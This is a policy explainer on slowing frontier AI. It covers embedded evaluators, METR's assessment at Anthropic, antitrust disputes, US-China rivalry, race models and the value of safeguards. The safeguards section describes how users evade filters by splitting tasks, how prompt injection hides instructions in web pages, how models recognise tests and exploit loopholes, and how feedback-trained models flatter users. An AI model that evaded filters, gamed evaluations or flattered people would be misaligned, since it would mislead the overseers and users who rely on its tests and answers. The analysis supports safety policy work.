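Embedded evaluators are the first of three steps that Amodei proposed in September, and he considers them the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training process as well as its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step is for frontier developers in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is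 an obstacle. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify their compliance.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. This is a good objection to any plan in which companies set their own limits. It applies less to Amodei's second essay, published in November, in which he asked for legislation on five principles:

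- Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a dangerous one even before release.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period would keep a much more capable new model out of capability research for a time.
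- Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security hadn't kept up.

States could go further than the new law in most areas, and obeying it wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but he finds even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate."

Lifland supports the first three principles but, like Westover, doubts the fifth. He would rather cap the computing power used for research, which an auditor can measure, than wait for someone to judge that safety has fallen behind.

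According to Michael Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay in training pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait for every new model, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks. The wait would therefore do more to slow progress, but only insiders can check it, whereas the training delay is easier for outsiders to notice.

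### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has provided the best evidence so far of what insiders can learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR kept a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

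METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark index gave 1.9, while an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. If evaluators with this much access can't narrow the range, a law that set a maximum speed of progress would be very hard to enforce. An inspector could more easily check compliance with a limit on computing power or a waiting period.

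METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

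Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research would help its rivals, and there is some evidence that knowing a rival's progress can worsen a race. But readers have to take METR's word for much of this. The American public may accept that if METR stays independent, but the Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept METR's word as proof that Anthropic was keeping to a limit.

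METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, it put its central estimate just below a factor of two and added that it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from Anthropic's data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

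The public statement may have been accurate, but it didn't mention how close the judgment was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An if-then rule like IFP's would depend on such judgments, and in this case a cooperative company and a careful evaluator read the same evidence differently.

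### The White House accord

The White House accord is much weaker than Amodei's plan. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The September text had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

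The auditors have no deadline, and none of the commitments concerns the pace of development. The companies also hire their own auditors and write their own standards, so an audit may show only whether a company followed its own rules, as under the Illinois bill. Still, a regulator that later wanted to enforce a limit would have auditors who already knew the companies.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

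Inspectors depend on employees talking to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made employees less willing to do so. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

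Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping secrets, and an employee who talks to an evaluator every day could break a rule without meaning to hide or expose anything. But even if OpenAI was justified, its remaining staff may now tell evaluators less. A clear written rule on what employees may share with an evaluator would do a lot to prevent this, and a law could require one.

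### American and Chinese statements

The United States and China have so far agreed to almost nothing that could be verified. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

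The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident like July's. But neither government has accepted a limit on development, and the term "guardrails" is too vague for an inspector to verify.

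### How much verification is enough?

People who insist on perfect verification may never agree to slow down, because they can never rule out another hidden data centre. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause now with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make pacing cheaper and more effective. It also warns against waiting until AI has fully automated software engineering, because developers might already have built something more dangerous by the time everyone agreed that this had happened.

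Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat. Suppose a developer is 60% sure that its rival is complying, and that inspectors would catch 70% of cheats and never accuse an honest company. If they find nothing, the developer can be about 83% sure, which is just enough in Grace's game. If it started only 40% sure, the inspectors would need to catch more than five in six cheats. Rivals who distrust each other therefore need considerably better inspection, which is one reason a treaty is harder to enforce than a domestic law.

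A government can also make up for weak inspection of companies with heavy penalties, but no court could fine China in this way. If cheating is worth $10 billion to a developer and the fine is $50 billion, cheating loses money on average when the chance of being caught is above 20%, provided the company can pay the fine. The AI Futures Project thinks that with harsh enough penalties, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce a minimum share for customers.

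*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. If that is right, the United States might be able to slow down modestly without knowing exactly what China is doing, though the argument gets weaker the longer the slowdown lasts.

Slowing AI with poor tools has its own dangers. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing soon, but says nobody has defined how it would work. He thinks policymakers will adopt a flawed version later if nobody develops the mechanisms now. The public may not wait for better mechanisms. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. josefely wrote the explainer partly because many people who want a slowdown don't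 know how hard it would be to enforce.

A trial run would help with both problems. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a safety share of 5% to 20%, low enough that a developer would lose little if the rules turned out to be bad. Auditors would learn how to trace computing power, and companies would find out which publication rules expose too much. The trial wouldn't need China's consent or any new hardware. If a government later wanted a stricter limit, it would know which checks had worked.

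## Who gains when AI developers are held back?

The leading developers say they can't slow down alone and need an agreement or a law. Their critics say either would greatly benefit those developers. Both could be right, because an agreement that ends a dangerous race can also protect the leading companies from competition.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or speed up. The payoffs below combine profit and safety in invented units, with A's first:

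| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A speeds up** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B slows down, A gets 8 by speeding up and 6 by slowing down. If B speeds up, A gets 3 by speeding up and 1 by slowing down. So A speeds up, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both speed up and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had slowed down.

This problem is harder than Grace's game with a 50% chance of disaster, where a developer that trusts its rival to hold back does best to hold back too. Here, trust isn't enough, because the developer would take advantage of its rival's restraint.

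Speeding up always gains a developer 2 units more than slowing down, so an enforced agreement works only if cheats lose more than 2 units on average. If the penalty is 4 units and inspectors catch 75% of cheats, the average loss is 3. A developer that speeds up then gets 5 units against a slow rival and 0 against a fast one, and would do better in both cases by slowing down. If inspectors catch only 25%, the average loss is 1 and both developers still speed up.

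A shared safety rule can have the same effect without a fine. Suppose a developer that speeds up gains its advantage mostly by skipping tests, and a law makes both developers finish the same tests before they release a model. If only one of them speeds up, it now gets 5 instead of 8, and the slower one gets 4 instead of 1. Slowing down is again better whatever the rival does. But the tests have to be demanding, because if they shifted only 1 unit from the faster developer to the slower one, both would still speed up.

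The same payoff table describes two companies that want to fix prices. Both profit if both charge more, but each is tempted to undercut the other. The payoffs leave out customers and everyone else, so they can't show whether an agreement between AI developers to slow down is a safety measure or a cartel.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

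A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each picks a safety level equal to the lower of μ/(en) and 1.

With μ at 2, so that capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

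| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and with five teams it probably won't, so it has less reason to be careful. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

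Surprisingly, knowing one another's progress can raise the danger. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead and enmity (e) is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Two teams that knew nothing about either team's capability would both have taken full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues add that public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

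This counts against having evaluators publish how fast each developer is improving. But the teams in the model have no agreement to enforce. Evaluators could make one possible, and that might matter much more. They could also report whether a company is keeping to a limit without revealing how close the race is.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams are usually safer. Competition authorities exist partly to stop such mergers. A market with three entrenched developers might be safer than one with ten but worse for customers, so people can object to restraining developers for commercial reasons without denying the risk.

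### Do calls for restraint serve the companies that make them?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July letter by writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes him and mentions another common suspicion, that big companies ask for safety rules to keep competitors out. The article calls this "a charge, not a proven motive," which is fair.

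The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* makes the charge in stronger terms, predicting that a pause would be a "regulatory moat" around today's leading developers. It compares Senator Sanders's plan to the License Raj, India's old system of business licences. Under that system, large companies hired lawyers and made friends in government, while rules meant to protect small producers kept them small.

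A slowdown's effect on the ranking of developers depends on its form. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a follower's scores 60. If the law caps every developer at 110, the follower can catch up, and the leader loses nearly all its advantage. If the law lets each developer gain 10 points a year, the gap stays at 40. A ban on new data centres could be even worse for the follower, because the leader keeps its existing chips.

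The charge that slowing AI development protects the leading companies from competitors is weak against the 2023 letter and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because both proposed caps. It is stronger against pacing. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," so he expects the leaders to keep their places. He has a practical reason to want this, since companies are unlikely to accept a plan that would make them lose their lead. But their interest in keeping it is also a good reason for legislators, rather than the companies, to choose the limit.

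Slowing down may also suit the companies' finances. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei wrote, Anthropic was preparing to go public and had just made a profit two quarters in a row.

Suppose each of two developers earns $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion of it on its next model, mostly to keep up with the other. If both cut that spending to $10 billion and keep their customers, each makes another $5 billion a year in profit. A developer that cut its spending alone might lose customers. Developers motivated by profit would then rather slow down together than alone, as would developers motivated by safety, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell which motive a developer has.

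The motive may also be weaker than it looks. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic expected to tell investors about more than $30 trillion in potential revenue, and a slowdown would delay some of that. Elon Musk also supported Amodei's proposal, although his company, SpaceXAI, isn't usually counted among the top three and would gain little from keeping the current ranking in place. This is modest evidence that the proposal is more than a way to protect the leading companies from competition.

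Sinofsky is right that a company can stop, but in the table a developer that slows down alone gets 1 instead of 3, and its rival gets 8 and carries on. If the rival is less careful, the public may be no safer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how this can keep a whole industry from slowing down. Each developer may believe that it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should be the one to keep going, but they can't all be the most careful.

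The companies do seem to feel trapped. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that their executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Pachocki, who helps lead OpenAI, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

Amodei has argued that a single company can still change how the others behave. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did, he says, those companies almost always became more interested in those practices. He also says Anthropic has given up revenue or a large part of its lead many times.

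This is his own account, but it is a plausible way for cheap practices to spread. It would work less well for a long halt, because a company that stopped would soon have less to offer recruits. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has a safety argument for being first, which its investors also want. The argument could still be correct, but outsiders should ask for better evidence than they would from a company with less to gain.

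### Safeguards can shut out competitors too

Safeguards can favour big companies too, though people who prefer them to a slowdown sometimes write as though only a slowdown could. Much of the cost of an audit is the same whatever the size of the company. If audits cost each company $2 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.01% of it on them, and a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 20%. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes this point about America's patchwork of state privacy laws, which fall hardest on small firms.

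According to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, the Illinois law is the first to require annual outside audits for large-scale models. A draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would require outside audits nationwide. Brookings also proposes a licence for every frontier model.

Most of the proposals protect small companies by applying these rules only to the largest models. A company that reaches the threshold must then pay the full cost of complying just as it starts to compete with the leaders. This is a drawback, but by then the company has raised a great deal of money, and an audit is a small part of its budget.

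Makers of open-weight models have a harder problem. Anyone can download and run these models, so the developer can't monitor their use, withdraw them, or stop people from removing their safeguards. If a licence requires any of those things, no open-weight model can qualify, however much its maker spends. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of wanting this result. He wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, and he told senators that open-source AI was going down "a very dangerous path." The article compares him to a drug company that designs the approval process for its competitors' generic drugs.

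Amodei's position does favour companies like his own, which keep their models closed, but the danger he describes is also real, because nobody can recall a downloaded model that helps people make a biological weapon. A fair test would apply the same limit on dangerous abilities to open and closed models, and let open-weight developers meet it in their own way, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. They would still find the test harder to pass, but for safety reasons.

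The Cato Institute worries more about officials than about incumbents. In July, it argued that an agency with the power to approve models would probably punish companies the government disliked, and that the temptation is greater when the product can produce speech (Cato Institute, 2026). In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston wants voluntary frameworks so that users choose the winners. Her worry applies to both a licensing office and an office that grants permission to resume after a pause, since officials in either office could refuse a company.

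Publicly funded safeguards are the least likely to protect incumbents. A government institute that tests models free of charge saves small developers money, and hospital defences or air filters do not affect competition between developers. A compulsory audit is somewhat worse for small firms, and a licence with vague standards is worse still. The effects of slowing developers down vary just as much. A cap on capability helps followers, a limit on the rate of progress mostly preserves the ranking, and a ban on new data centres favours whoever built first. Publicly funded safeguards therefore have an advantage over slowing developers down in this respect, but a licence has no such advantage over a well-designed cap.

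### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law is mostly designed to push competitors toward the bottom right corner of the table, where both speed up, because customers usually gain from that. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, and Felstead thinks a joint pause could count as one.

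He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit:

- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low, because there is no agreement.
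- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- If they all sign a formal agreement to pause, they risk automatic condemnation.

Notification, verification and penalties for leaving would make a pause work, but in court they would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. A safety defence might not succeed. An association of engineers once argued to the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers because the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. But a company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused, which makes its lawyers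 cautious long before a judge rules.

The first suit came within a week of Amodei's September essay. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on 18 September in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They say the companies largely made the agreement on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with the essay, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They also cite the July employees' letter as an early sign of coordination.

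The plaintiffs, who are subscribers, don't object if each company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask the government for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety. So the dispute is mainly about who may decide to slow down. The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives publicly endorsed the same idea, but they didn't publicly commit to delaying particular products. There could be evidence of such a commitment in private messages.

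Amodei had anticipated the problem. His essay said the government should mediate talks between developers or "at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

The idea of an antitrust exemption has drawn criticism. Senator Hawley, who has some sympathy for a pause, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The idea did have some support in Congress, where senators tried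 to add an exemption to a defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

People also disagree about how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Letting companies compare test results is much easier to justify than letting them agree on release dates.

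In November, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors whether an agreement among rivals to slow down for safety needs special protection. It offered them two answers, one of which was that no exemption is needed because existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. Miller takes a similar view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, and thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument about waivers suggests.

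That seems right for safeguards. Developers can probably share test methods and failure reports under present law, and guidance would reassure their lawyers. It is less convincing for a binding slowdown, where clear guidance might only confirm that the agreement is illegal. Felstead proposes that Congress require developers to stop at specified capability levels. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, and elected officials would be accountable for the limit. He thinks Congress is unlikely to act soon, though.

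### The rival abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese developers are "not far behind" in model intelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones.

The true gap may be wider than the gap between public models, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. This may help explain why the AI Futures Project thinks the leaders could stop for about a year before a rival caught up.

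Suppose American developers lead Chinese developers by only three months. If the Americans slow to half speed and the Chinese don't, the gap closes by half a month each month, so the lead lasts six months. It lasts 15 months if the Americans work at 80% of full speed, and three if they stop completely. A one-year lead would last four times as long in each case. So one country could slow down mildly for a year or so without losing even a short lead, but a strict slowdown would require a much longer one.

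This arithmetic holds only if followers keep their own pace, and they may not, because copying a proven method is easier than finding a new one. If Chinese progress depends partly on American discoveries, it would slow too, and the last part of the gap would be the hardest to close. The effect on misuse is less reassuring, because when the followers' best models are open-weight, a smaller gap means that anyone can download a model close to the frontier.

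Leicht considers a pause in one country worse than none. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critical reply, says that he implicitly treats a pause as a new random draw from a fixed set of possible futures, which nobody should want if the present situation is better than average. But legislators can choose when to pause and which policies to keep, such as export controls on chips, so the result needn't be random. Leicht argues more convincingly that a hurried Congress might leave those policies out.

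The economist Christian Catalini asked about the July letter, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" President Trump gave much the same reason for rejecting the September proposals, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." NUS, Singapore's national university, argues that the rivalry makes it strategically irrational for either country to comply with a joint pause. The countries face the same choice as the developers in the two-developer table, with no court above them to enforce an agreement.

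The Chinese government did not welcome the September proposals either. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* feature reported that China called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook," and that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said such confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already interpreted Anthropic's June call for a pause option as part of a longer effort to increase the company's influence on policy.

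China has an obvious reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal that the two countries coordinate on safety while America keeps restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese developers would be agreeing to slow down while they are behind, like the follower in the earlier example, which is 40 points behind and limited to gaining 10 points a year. A common cap on capability would be much easier for China to accept because Chinese developers could catch up to the cap, but America would be much more reluctant to offer it for the same reason.

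## Do safeguards reduce risk?

People who prioritize building safeguards assume that safeguards make AI less dangerous. Critics doubt this because current safeguards may be too weak, safety work may help companies build more capable models, and people who feel protected may take more risks.

The first doubt has the best evidence. Existing safeguards reduce ordinary misuse, but determined attackers often get past them, and there is much less reason to trust them against a model that tries to evade them. The other two doubts are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker.

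### What current safeguards can stop

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, reviews research published before December 2025. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. They can also run an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits its effects on the outside world.

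Filters are among the better safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues call them very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. But a persistent user can sometimes get past them, for instance by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions and asking each in a separate conversation. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, but attackers look for new ones. Participants in one project found more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

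The trend is fairly encouraging. In prompt injection, a common attack, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The share of these attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high.

Bengio and colleagues recommend several layers of protection because each layer has gaps. How much the layers help depends on whether they share gaps. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if an attack that gets past one filter has a 50% chance of getting past each of the others, one in forty gets past all three. Filters built on similar models may well miss similar attacks.

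Developers are also getting better at finding the gaps themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of matching or beating the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached that goal in October, three months early, with a largely automated system. This helps if the company fixes what it finds. The result also suggests that attackers with a strong model could automate the search, though they wouldn't have Anthropic's inside knowledge.

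Tests of AI models have become less reliable. Companies and governments use them to help decide whether a model is fit for release, but models now more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that a model is safe, but their methods don't yet work on large models and assume that the real world will resemble the test.

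*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Safeguards against loss of control could therefore weaken even as those against misuse keep improving.

Nobody knows how much harm safeguards have prevented. Most of the evidence comes from attacks staged by researchers, and Bengio and colleagues say that poor incident reporting makes the effect in real use hard to judge. A safeguard that halves the success rate of attacks in a laboratory could halve the number of disasters, or leave it unchanged if attackers try more often.

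### Moonshot's experiment

A better way to measure a safeguard is to train one version of a model with it and another without it. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this before releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People can remove the filters from a model they download, so Moonshot tried to make the model itself less useful to attackers by cutting cyberattack material from its training.

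*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tested the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills. The model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

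The safeguard worked, but modestly. It doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, which reversed only a sixth of the roughly 57 percentage points that training had added to the success rate since K3. An attacker who could try two such flaws would still have about a 96% chance of exploiting at least one, if the outcomes are independent.

Moonshot didn't set out to build a hacking model, but the ability grew as the company scaled up its later training, which included a great deal of ordinary programming and some security material. Moonshot removed the security material and kept the programming because customers want a model that can write code, and much of the hacking skill apparently remained.

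This method may suit biology better. Bengio and colleagues found that removing data seems to work better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour. A coding assistant needs to understand how programs break, but it probably doesn't need virology.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that it didn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers already had something slightly stronger. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders who look after old and neglected software.

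This is a reasonable defence of one release, but a weaker one of a series of releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten successive releases is 5% more dangerous than the one before, the tenth is about 63% more dangerous than the model that preceded the first.

The comparison is more informative than the finished model's score alone because it shows what the safeguard achieved. Outside testers could ask other developers for the same comparison. The British and American institutes already have some experience with Moonshot's models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers their joint work on K3, including a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack.

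### Safer models also sell better

A more reliable model is safer, but customers will also pay more for it. Higher sales attract investment, which pays for the chips used to train the next model. Safety research can therefore speed up the development of dangerous models even when it works as intended.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. Researchers who worried about AI safety helped develop the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of an OpenAI model trained this way to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into the industry.

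Training models on human approval made chatbots more pleasant to use, and it also improved safety by teaching them to refuse dangerous requests. However, models trained this way sometimes flatter people instead of correcting them. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots pleasant and would probably have found another way to do it. Safety researchers' work on this method may have brought the AI boom forward, but nobody knows by how much.

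Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how much danger the safeguard removes and how much other safety work would have removed in the lost time. Suppose a safeguard removes 30% of the danger from all future models but brings those models three months earlier. If other safety work would have cut the danger by 2% in each of those months, a reduction of about 6% is lost, and the safeguard still reduces the danger by about 26% overall. It would have to bring the models forward by almost 18 months to cancel out its benefit. A safeguard that removed only 3% of the danger would make things slightly worse if it also brought the models three months earlier.

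This favours safeguards that greatly improve safety but add little to sales. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents hardly makes a chatbot more attractive to customers. A method that makes an AI agent finish its tasks more reliably is safety work in one sense, but companies would pay for it anyway.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) looks for a related problem in the tests researchers use to track safety. A model might get a better safety score simply because it is more capable. A company could then present ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety, a practice called safetywashing.

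Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, for dozens of chat models. They then calculated how closely that score correlated with the results of each safety test. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models almost always do better on the safety test, one near −1 means that they do worse, and one near 0 means that capability and safety results are barely related. They also compared the safety results with the computing power used to train each model.

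Scores on many of the safety tests, including those for truthfulness and moral knowledge, were highly correlated with capability. Resistance to attack was much less correlated with capability. On tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, more capable models were more dangerous.

A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capabilities. Users benefit from a truthful model however it became truthful, but a donor who pays for more truthfulness may be buying something the next model would have had anyway. Ren and colleagues point out that a meaningless test would also have a low correlation, so a low correlation isn't enough to show that a test is good.

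Those models are now more than two years old, but newer evidence supports the more worrying half of the result. Moonshot's model became far better at hacking as its general abilities grew, and developers find oversight harder as models improve. More capable models may be more truthful by default, but dangerous knowledge and hidden misbehaviour will need separate solutions. Funding for safety research probably does the most good on those two problems.

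### Did the people who warned about AI speed it up?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who feared superintelligence did more than almost anyone to accelerate its development, by convincing ambitious founders and investors that it was possible and would be immensely powerful.

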